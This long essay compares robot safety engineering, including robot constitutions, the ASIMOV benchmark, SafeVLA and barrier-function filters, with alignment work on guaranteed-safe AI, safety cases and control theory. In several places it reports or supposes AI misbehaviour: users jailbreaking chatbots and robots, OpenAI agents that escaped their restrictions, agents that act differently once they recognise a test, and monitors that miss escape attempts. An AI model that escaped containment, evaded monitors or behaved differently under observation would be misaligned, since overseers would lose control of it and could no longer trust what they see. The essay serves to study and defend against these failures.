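Current designs spread the checks over several layers. Suppose someone asks the delivery robot to take a hot coffee to a visitor:

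1. **Refusal.** The model rejects plainly harmful requests, such as throwing the coffee at the visitor.
2. **Judgement of context.** The model looks at the scene and notices, for example, that the visitor is a toddler.
3. **Motion planning.** A VLA or a conventional planner chooses a path and a grip that keep the cup upright and away from people.
4. **Low-level limits.** A controller caps speed and force, and a protective stop halts the robot if someone comes too close.

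Robots largely inherit the first layer from chatbots. Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind's newest reasoning model for robots, builds on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash. It follows Google's rules on harmful content about as well as Flash does, according to the company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The fourth layer comes from industrial robotics. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) places force limits, speed limits, protective stops and permissions below the model, so that safety never depends on the model's judgement alone. But a force limit is the same for hot coffee and cold water, so only the upper layers can prevent a scald.

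### Rules written in English

In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall this objection and note that foundation models can now take such rules in English. A robot constitution is a list of rules included in the model's prompt. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, an alignment method in which a language model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles.

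The team generated its rules from examples instead of writing them by hand. For photographs from robots and people doing everyday tasks, a vision-language model proposed a dangerous change, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. The vision-language model then described several situations, with good and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw, for example, might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler. The model then wrote rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

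A second program looked for exceptions to rules. For example, a robot surgeon that followed Asimov's first law literally would refuse to operate, because any cut injures the patient. The program amended the law to allow for minimising harm, then searched for the next exception. After ten rounds, the rules had usually become general and wordy.

Sermanet and colleagues also released the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of tests that draws on images, American hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. Models judge whether an instruction is undesirable and are scored on how often they agree with people. Amending one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, and the best constitution reached 84.3 per cent. Even with the best constitution, the model disagreed with people in nearly one case in six, though some of these disagreements may be matters of taste, because "undesirable"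 is broader than "unsafe". The team intended the constitutions for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

A constitution resembles a failure set written in words, but a safety filter could not use most of it in calculations. For example, one rule prohibits the robot from swinging its arm "at high speed near any person", leaving the model to interpret "high speed" and "near". The separation formula in ISO/TS 15066, by contrast, gives an engineer a distance for each speed.

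### How well models recognise physical danger

A second version of the benchmark more closely resembles a robot's work. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues used it in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) to test models available in September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of the three large models |
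| Judge whether the danger is severe | 88.7% correct, average of the three |
| Judge how an action changes the danger | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe the danger is after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow | Broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

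In the last task, a model might be told that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kg and then have to point to everything in a picture that the robot may lift. Limits that depended on the shape of the gripper caused the most errors. The models were good at recognising danger in a story, but much worse at working out what a particular robot should do about it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also misjudged the last moment to intervene by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 1.2 m. Smaller models generally did worse, but robots often need them because they respond quickly and can run on board.

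Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 pictures with constraints, adding examples of step-by-step reasoning. It broke the constraints less often than any of the major models. In the final stage, the model lost reward whenever it pointed to a forbidden object, which is a penalty method rather than constrained reinforcement learning.

### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind released its newest robot models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the vision-language-action model (VLA) can control a whole humanoid robot. Another model, ER 2, plans the task and calls the VLA to carry out each step, so ER 2 can also stop the robot between steps or ask a person for help.

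In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 followed safety instructions and detected nearby people better than its predecessor and other frontier models. The model halted a humanoid robot when someone was close and resumed work only once the area was clear. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when uncertain.

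These are the company's own tests, and they do not show that ER 2 could replace a certified sensor. In a separate test, ER 2 had to find the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3 per cent accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Detecting a person may be easier, but an engineer calculating a separation distance needs the worst-case delay rather than the average.

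Google DeepMind's model card forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transport and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Its earlier page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, says the models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory could use this ability alongside a laser scanner, but not in place of one.

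### SafeVLA

Another approach is to train the VLA itself to avoid harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeVLA*, using the constrained optimisation that Safe RLHF had applied to a chatbot. Three of the seven authors had also worked on Safe RLHF, so this is another case of researchers taking a method with them to a new area.

The simulated robot had three tasks in furnished homes: find an object in one of several rooms, pick up an object in front of it, or do both. The researchers counted five kinds of unsafe behaviour:

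- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a narrow corner
- hitting something the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
- damaging fragile things near the target
- making a precarious object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

Each violation added 1 to the cost. The team started from SPOC, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, and used an adjustable multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit. It compared the result with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the safety cost from the reward. Poliformer, a navigation method, used reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the average cost per attempt.

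| Method | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SPOC (the starting model) | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| Poliformer | 80.4%, 9.2 | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA cut the cost by 83.58 per cent compared with FLaRe. This figure matches the reduction in the three costs added together, so it depends mostly on the combined task. The reductions on the separate tasks were 85, 95 and 81 per cent, and success rates were about three percentage points higher on average. (Another table in the paper gives a cost of 9.0 instead of 8.1 for the combined task, which would lower the overall reduction to 82 per cent.)

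The results depended heavily on the training scenes. When the team trained the robot with the same constrained algorithm in simple one-room scenes without the built-in hazards, the safety cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5 per cent. These scenes gave the robot fewer chances to learn what was dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the robot on tasks that it almost never completed. FLaRe's average cost on these tasks was 71.7, compared with 2.2 for SafeVLA, which tended to stop moving when it found no way forward. But SafeVLA's training was less effective when appearances changed. With unfamiliar colours, its cost for picking up an object rose from 0.4 to 1.8, still well below FLaRe's cost under normal conditions. The team also demonstrated the pick-up task on a real two-armed robot, though a demonstration does not show how often the robot would fail.

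A safety engineer would probably object to the limit itself. Zhang and colleagues set it at a fifth of FLaRe's cost, so it depends on how unsafe another robot was rather than on what people would tolerate. A robot that averages eight violations per fetching task is much safer than FLaRe, but few people would want it at home. The cost also counts a bump in a corner and a falling knife equally.

### The case for several layers

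*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, April 2026) argues that aligning the underlying model is not enough. Researchers have shown that people can make robots controlled by foundation models act unsafely despite the manufacturers' safeguards.

Their argument also covers requests made without harmful intent. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) quotes the senior author, George Pappas, who says that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. A robot therefore has to judge whether a reasonable request is safe in its surroundings. The paper recommends explicit rules such as constitutions, checks at several stages of the system, and training data that show when an action is safe. Robey says that shutting robots down at preset limits was once enough because engineers could anticipate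 most of the risks.

Chatbots need context too, since the right answer to a question about a drug dose can depend on who is asking. But a chatbot can often ask a question before it answers, while a robot that is already pouring a liquid has less time to ask.

As in a chemical plant, extra safety layers help most if they fail independently. Suppose a robot's planner misses one hazard in ten, and a second model that checks its plans also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss one hazard in 100. But if the models learned from similar data, the second could miss half of the hazards the first missed, and both would then miss one in 20.

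*LEASH* (2026) adds three checkpoints, or gates, to a robot, but the planner and all three gates use the same safety policy. This prevents them from contradicting one another, but all four could miss a hazard that the policy leaves out. A laser scanner makes very different mistakes from a language model, so it is a better second layer against collisions. Independent checks are harder to build for semantic harms. For the peanut biscuits, an office could keep a list of allergies and have the robot scan food labels, but other hazards would need different checks.

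### Joined or only stacked?

These robots have brought people and money from the two fields together. Pappas and Vijay Kumar, who co-wrote *Beyond alignment*, are engineering professors who work on robots, and the paper's funders included DARPA, NSF and Coefficient Giving. Papers on these robots also cite work from both fields. Sermanet and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and Santos and colleagues' work on spoken constraints. Zhang and colleagues cite RLHF, Altman's book on constrained decision processes and the DeepMind gridworlds. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) cites direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models, as well as RT-2 and SafeVLA.

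The overlap is incomplete. Jindal and colleagues cite alignment papers and industrial safety standards, but nothing on barrier functions or reachability. These papers were also likely to cite both fields because they are about language models in robots. They show that the fields share a subject, but don't show that the rest of the two fields have grown closer.

The methods are a stricter test of whether the fields are connected. In a stacked system, the language model approves the task and a separate filter prevents collisions, but neither changes what the other allows. In a joined system, a judgement about meaning changes which movements the filter allows.

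Suppose the braking robot is carrying coffee at 1 m/s towards a child 2 m away, and can brake at up to 1 m/s². Its barrier function is h = D − v²/(2a) − m, where D is the distance to the child and m is the required clearance. With the usual clearance of half a metre, h is 1 m, and with α = 1 the filter requires no braking yet. If the model raises the clearance to 1.5 m because the coffee is hot and the robot is near a child, h is zero and the filter requires full braking. A stacked system would continue at the same speed.

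Most recent designs are closer to stacking. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* keeps the hard limits below the model. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer of explicit constraints while the robot works, arguing that reinforcement learning alone leaves safety as a soft objective. SafeVLA instead builds safety into the policy, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out, but its hazards come from a list the researchers wrote for a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) also trains under constraints and uses a video world model to predict the safety costs of future actions.

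*ShieldVLA* (2026) goes furthest towards joining the two. It trains a reachability value function on safety scores that a vision-language model assigns to camera images using a written rubric. During training, the robot pursues reward where the value function indicates it is safe and practises recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by 57 per cent on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

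The drawback is that a model's misinterpretation of a situation can now make the robot move wrongly. The most accurate vision-language model that Tabbara and colleagues tried missed nearly half of the failures, and a value function trained on such judgements could treat a dangerous state as safe. Stacking avoids this problem because the model's misjudgements cannot weaken the collision filter underneath.

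Letting the model add restrictions but never remove them can provide some of both advantages. The robot's half metre would then be a minimum, and the model could raise it to 1.5 m for a child but not reduce it. Santos and colleagues' robot worked this way when it added a taped-off area to its map. If the model failed to notice the child, the filter would still prevent ordinary collisions, but the robot might come too close with the coffee. Too many added restrictions could also stop the robot from working.

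### What the standards cover

Current industrial standards fit the lower layers well. A company can let a foundation model control a factory robot, like the neural network that controls cooling, if separate, certified equipment provides the protective stop. But a certified stop does not prevent the robot from gently carrying out a harmful instruction, and such instructions are most likely in the public places and service jobs that ISO 10218 does not cover.

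Jindal and colleagues used ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 as a guide in choosing the physical limits for their benchmark. They hope that better models will eventually meet IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, a related standard for machinery. Models are still far from doing so. Even SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the right moment to intervene by more than half a second in 44 per cent of videos. The comparison is rough, because some of Gemini's estimates were early and the benchmark concentrates on unusual accidents. A benchmark score also does not give the failure rate that a safety function needs for its actual conditions of use.

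Conditions also change after a robot enters service. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda, calls for systems that keep checking whether their safety assumptions still hold and switch to a safe fallback when one fails. The delivery robot, for example, might need to detect that the office has opened a nursery on the same floor.

*ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model but does not certify the whole system or determine what a robot may do at a given site. The paper promotes its own certification scheme, but Google DeepMind's restrictions on use support the first criticism. The second would apply even if the model scored perfectly, because a humanoid that is acceptable in an empty warehouse may not be acceptable in a nursery.

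## Can guarantees extend to open-ended agents?

To prove that a robot will stop in time, an engineer needs a model of its dynamics, a bound on the model's error, a specification of what counts as failure, and brakes strong enough to prevent it. All four are available for a delivery robot in a corridor, but they are much harder to obtain for an agent that writes programs, uses the internet and persuades people.

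Suppose an office gives a software agent £1,000 to book hotel rooms for a conference. The agent writes a program to compare prices, sends requests to booking sites and emails hotel managers to ask for discounts.

| What a guarantee needs | Writing the program | Using booking sites | Persuading managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the dynamics | The rules of the programming language | Partial, because other companies run the sites | No precise model of how a given person will react |
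| Bound on the model's error | Small if the hardware and borrowed code work as assumed | Usually unknown | Unknown |
| Specification | Possible for some properties, such as never paying twice | Possible for simple limits, such as a list of approved sites | Hard, because people disagree about what counts as unfair pressure |
| Means to intervene | Refuse to run the program | Block a request before it goes out | Hold an email, but not undo its effect once someone has read it |

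The tests of safety filters for language agents avoided most of these gaps by using simulated roads and shops with simple definitions of failure.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, proposes an ambitious plan for filling the gaps. It argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

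Their alternative has three parts. A world model predicts how the system's outputs will affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier checks its outputs before anyone uses them, much as a robot's safety filter can work with any task policy.

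Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which would probably include the learned world models in some robot filters. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causes and effects in the model. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Even perfect physics would not be enough to answer some questions, such as whether a new molecule is toxic, which also depends on facts about human cells.

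People are especially hard to model, so the proposal lets the model list what each person might do without predicting which they will choose. The verifier then checks that the agent's plan is safe in every case. Suppose the booking agent wants to send binding offers of £400 to three hotels. If all three accept, the office owes £1,200, so the verifier rejects the plan. The verifier would allow two offers, which can cost at most £800, however likely the managers are to accept. The method makes the agent cautious, and the guarantee fails if a manager does something not on the list, such as charging twice.

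Specifications have a separate scale, from 0 to 7. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language, as with the robot constitutions. At level 3, people write formal rules for limited properties, such as a spending cap. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation. Specifications become harder to write further up the scale. For example, a rule against harmful advice needs a detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on what happens when someone follows it. A developer could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to read the system's beliefs.

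For verifiers, levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised checks to automated attacks that use the network's internal states. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require at least level 8, at which the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possibilities it has not covered. A level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero according to the world model. The proof may be too long for anyone to read, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so people only need to understand that program.

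### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions, they add, and a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

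This last argument is weaker than it looks. An agent planning a theft has to predict the results of its own plan, while a verifier has to cover every way harm could happen. The agent's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network that nobody can interpret. And some agents will cause accidents because their model of the world is poor.

Proponents of formal guarantees reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty of writing one is not specific to proofs. That is true, but a proof can give false confidence in a bad specification. Suppose an agent has to write a sorting program and prove that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof would be correct. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. That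 addition completes the specification for sorting, but a specification for "negotiate fairly with hotels" could not be completed so easily.

Guarantees are also expensive, because even simple properties of ordinary software can take specialists a long time to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to train AI systems to do this work while interacting only with a theorem prover. They also expect the cost per system to fall once researchers have developed good specifications and methods that developers can reuse.

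Their most convincing reply is to start with narrow tasks. They suggest building computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and using AI to translate programs from one language to another with a proof that both versions do the same thing. But their examples also include an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate, which would need a model of the climate and of the ecosystems that depend on it.

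### Small risks over long runs

Where a proof of zero risk is impossible, a verifier may still be able to prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. For an agent that takes many steps, the bound on each step has to be very small. If each step independently has a probability ε of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Steps | Risk if ε is 0.0001 | Risk if ε is 0.000001 |
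|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% | 9.5% |

Dalrymple and colleagues use the same calculation for errors in the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A real agent's failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one in 100 versions of an agent has a flaw that makes it fail on 1 per cent of its steps, and the other versions never fail. The average risk is still 0.0001 per step, but a version chosen at random has only about a 1 per cent chance of failing within 10,000 steps. If an office ran 1,000 copies of the flawed version for that many steps, though, practically all of them would fail.

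OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access.

Testing cannot easily show that an agent's failure rate is low enough for long runs. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million steps, a developer would need about 3 million independent test steps without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. An agent that can recognise a test might also behave differently once deployed.

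Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent for a limited time and then verifying it again, which makes each proof easier. But ten runs of 1,000 steps carry the same total risk as one run of 10,000, unless someone uses the checks between runs to find and fix problems.

### Perrier's case for control theory

In *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment, partly because it has tools for systems that are noisy and not fully understood. He thinks alignment researchers rely too heavily on observations of particular models and seldom study how different safeguards affect one another. His "Alignment Control Stack" divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to government policy. Ideally, the controls at each layer would guarantee some limit on that layer's behaviour that the next layer could rely on.

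Perrier illustrates the idea with a toy model of two layers, training and behaviour:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ

yₜ = c·wₜ + vₜ

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the change made during training, and y is a score for the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity. The fixed, known numbers in c determine how each weight affects the score, and ξ and v are random noise. The aim is to keep y near a target while keeping the corrections small. Standard methods give the best estimate of the weights from the score, and the best correction based on that estimate. If there is only one weight, and errors and corrections are penalised equally, the best rule removes about 62 per cent of the estimated error at each step.

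The example shows that engineers can treat training and behaviour as one control problem if both are linear and the noise follows a bell curve. It does not show that language models meet these conditions. In a real model, the effect of changing one weight depends on the other weights and on the prompt, so no fixed c describes it. Even in the toy model, minimising the average cost does not rule out a very bad score.

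The controller in the toy model also misses some changes when there is more than one weight. Suppose the score is the sum of two weights. If one rises by 5 and the other falls by 5, the score stays the same. If random noise keeps pushing the weights in directions that leave the score unchanged, the error in the controller's estimate grows without limit, and the equation for Perrier's steady estimation rule has no solution. A large model would have billions of such directions. In practice, developers can read the weights directly, but they don't know which weights would make the model safe.

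Perrier argues that control theory can apply to language models despite their complexity, because robust and stochastic control can handle uncertainty and approximate models can still provide useful bounds. But a robust controller needs a limit on its model's error, and his example assumes that the model is exact apart from random noise. Perrier makes a better case for recording what each safeguard assumes than for expecting guarantees about language models.

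### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has tried to put the ideas behind guaranteed safe AI into practice through a programme first directed by Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, its budget is £59 million. Dalrymple's plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. One group of teams would build tools for modelling and proof, a second would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results.

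ARIA dropped the main part of the AI training work by the end of November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved £18 million to the tools.

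Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

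Verifying a firewall is different from proving that an agent is safe. A verified firewall would block the attacks covered by its specification without anyone having to model the attacker's goals. It would not stop an agent from persuading an employee to reveal a password.

The programme has also funded eight projects, with a total of £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in real use. ARIA says the targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It reviews new proposals each quarter, and teams that applied by 31 October 2026 were due to hear back by 30 November.

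Ammann reports no finished application in the May 2026 plan. Her evidence that the approach can work comes from an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort needed for such proofs has grown quickly with the size of the system, and the current programme, due to end in late 2027, is a bet that AI can change this. Ammann also warns that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

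### Safety cases

Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe can still make a structured argument that it is, which safety engineers call a safety case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which requires a clear and valid argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible", but says that a safety case should ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

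For example, a company might claim that a training run will not harm anyone outside its network. It could support this with three narrower claims: the agent cannot reach the internet, staff would notice if it did, and they could stop it in time. The evidence might include attempts to break out of the system, measurements of how often the monitors miss an escape, and emergency drills. The safety case could also use a proof about the firewall as evidence for the first claim.

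After several of its agents escaped their restrictions, OpenAI proposed using such arguments during training. In August 2026, it was already holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

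卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, that the documentation must cover the training itself, the barriers that contain the model, and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the affected run stops automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

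The people who write safety cases usually want the project to go ahead, an obvious weakness that the dissenting report addresses. But the dissenter and the senior reviewers also work for the company. OpenAI's guidelines give auditors enough access to check the argument, though how much this helps will depend on how independent the auditors are. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model.

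The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the measures would be enough but thought that fully carrying them out would be a large improvement. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, is more sceptical about what rules can achieve. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the industry's culture and says that OpenAI's rush between launches leaves too little room for care. He wants AI companies to have backup protections like those at nuclear plants. He was not specifically criticising safety cases, but a rushed team could treat one as paperwork.

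By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also said it believed frontier training should have no live internet access. That simplifies the safety case, which no longer has to cover everything an agent might do online during training. It still has to cover what the agent might do once people start using the model for work.

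OpenAI's leaders then proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed an agreed capability threshold, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published perplexity figures also came from its internal code, so a regulator could not use them to check independently whether a model had crossed a threshold.

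## Is the separation costly or a sensible division of labour?

Few of the guarantees that engineers can prove for robots still hold for open-ended agents, so alignment researchers might lose little by not engaging with that work. Researchers in several neighbouring fields disagree, saying that alignment researchers repeat old work, mistake familiar problems for new ones and ignore how whole organisations fail.

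### The case that it is costly

*Alignment Gaps*, a forum post, compares four alignment topics with older academic work. Its main complaint is that alignment preprints often leave out highly relevant peer-reviewed papers that use other terms. One example is AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges which gave the better information. Computer scientists had already spent about two decades studying formal versions of such exchanges, with rules about who may speak, how to challenge a claim and what counts as winning. The original debate preprint did not mention this research, and others later rewrote its informal scheme as a formal system of this kind.

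The post is weaker evidence about robots, because it mentions safe reinforcement learning only in a short list of related subjects. The author also admits to knowing formal methods better than machine learning. The post praises a preprint on cooperation between AI systems for covering earlier work well.

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a 2026 position paper, makes the complaint about reinforcement learning directly. It comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning, apparently from a workshop called AIWILD, according to a listing by Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The paper points out that a software agent makes observations, gets feedback on its progress and takes actions with delayed consequences. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this kind of problem for decades, so the paper concludes that they already have tools for diagnosing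 and fixing agents' failures.

The shared formulation proves less than the title suggests. Researchers can write almost any series of decisions, including a chess game or a government's budget, as a Markov decision process, but doing so does not give them a cost function or a model of what happens next. The paper also predicts that software agents will expose fundamental gaps in reinforcement learning theory, which implies that the existing tools will not always be enough.

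Safety engineers have a broader objection. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety. They say most AI safety work tries to improve one component, the model, through alignment, benchmarks or filters. Like Leveson, they blame many disasters on the whole system rather than on one part. For example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew before the Challenger space shuttle exploded that its seals could fail, but the organisation did not act.

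In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote. He notes that the report mentions system safety methods but leaves them out of its executive summary and recommendations. Dobbe, who also follows Leveson, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

Part of this dispute is about which risks to study. Many alignment researchers consider questions about hypothetical future AI the most important, but Kroll and colleagues dismiss those questions. Someone can accept their account of Challenger and still want to know whether a future model would deceive its operators.

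### What each field may be missing

The critics think alignment researchers pay too little attention to recovery, worst cases and hazard analysis. Li and Zhao (2026) say in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that developers took the chatbot method of training a model to refuse unsafe requests and applied it to agents that move money and delete records. Pandya and colleagues built their recovery guardrail because refusal is not always safe for such agents. Most of the alignment papers in Navaie's small pilot study did not report any worst cases.

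*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* reports a larger count, based on the titles of all 28,560 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2023 to 2025. It found 8 to 12 papers on safety during training for every paper on safety in deployment. Titles are a rough guide, though, and the count omits the robotics and control conferences where many safety filter researchers publish.

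Alignment researchers reply that control engineers and safe reinforcement learning researchers take the objective as given, study tasks with clear limits and seldom plan for a machine that looks for ways around its safeguards. Some specialists in hazard analysis accept part of this. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three hazard analysis methods to an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents internally. One method is used to study how small, ordinary variations in people's work can add up to an accident. It assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls, so it would not cover an agent that was. The team also rejected several standard methods, partly because there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophic loss of control.

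Engineers are more familiar with wrong objectives than this reply suggests. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that chose patients for extra care, using their past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Alignment researchers would call this a misspecified objective.

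### The case for a division of labour

One reader of *Alignment Gaps* replied that the post sometimes sounded like asking why a paper on human psychology had not cited one on mice. Psychologists who study people should know that research on mice exists but need not discuss it in every paper. Similarly, a paper on how to interpret deep neural networks can ignore decision trees, a much simpler kind of model. But the reader also admitted not having known about the older work on argumentation, which supports the post's complaint.

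The author answered that researchers should at least do a quick search. If they find related work, they can mention it, explain why it does not apply, or try it and show where it fails. But a quick search works only when both fields use the same words. Otherwise, finding the right paper may take someone who knows both vocabularies. Learning a new method also takes much longer than a quick search.

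The comparison with mice is convincing when the systems have little in common. A formula for contact forces can help prevent a factory robot from crushing someone's hand, but it would not stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice. In 2017, Leike and colleagues also divided the work by time, describing the long-term problems of powerful general systems as "complementary" to the short-term problems of deploying current ones. This distinction is harder to maintain now that companies use general agents.

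Philosophers have raised another objection to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that many projects meant to prevent harm from AI do not use recognisable engineering methods. If the fields merged and reviewers expected a hazard analysis in every paper, they might reject useful research, such as work on what people want from an AI system.

Borrowing can also create false confidence. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 by citing the subsystem's good record in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and several fatal accidents followed.

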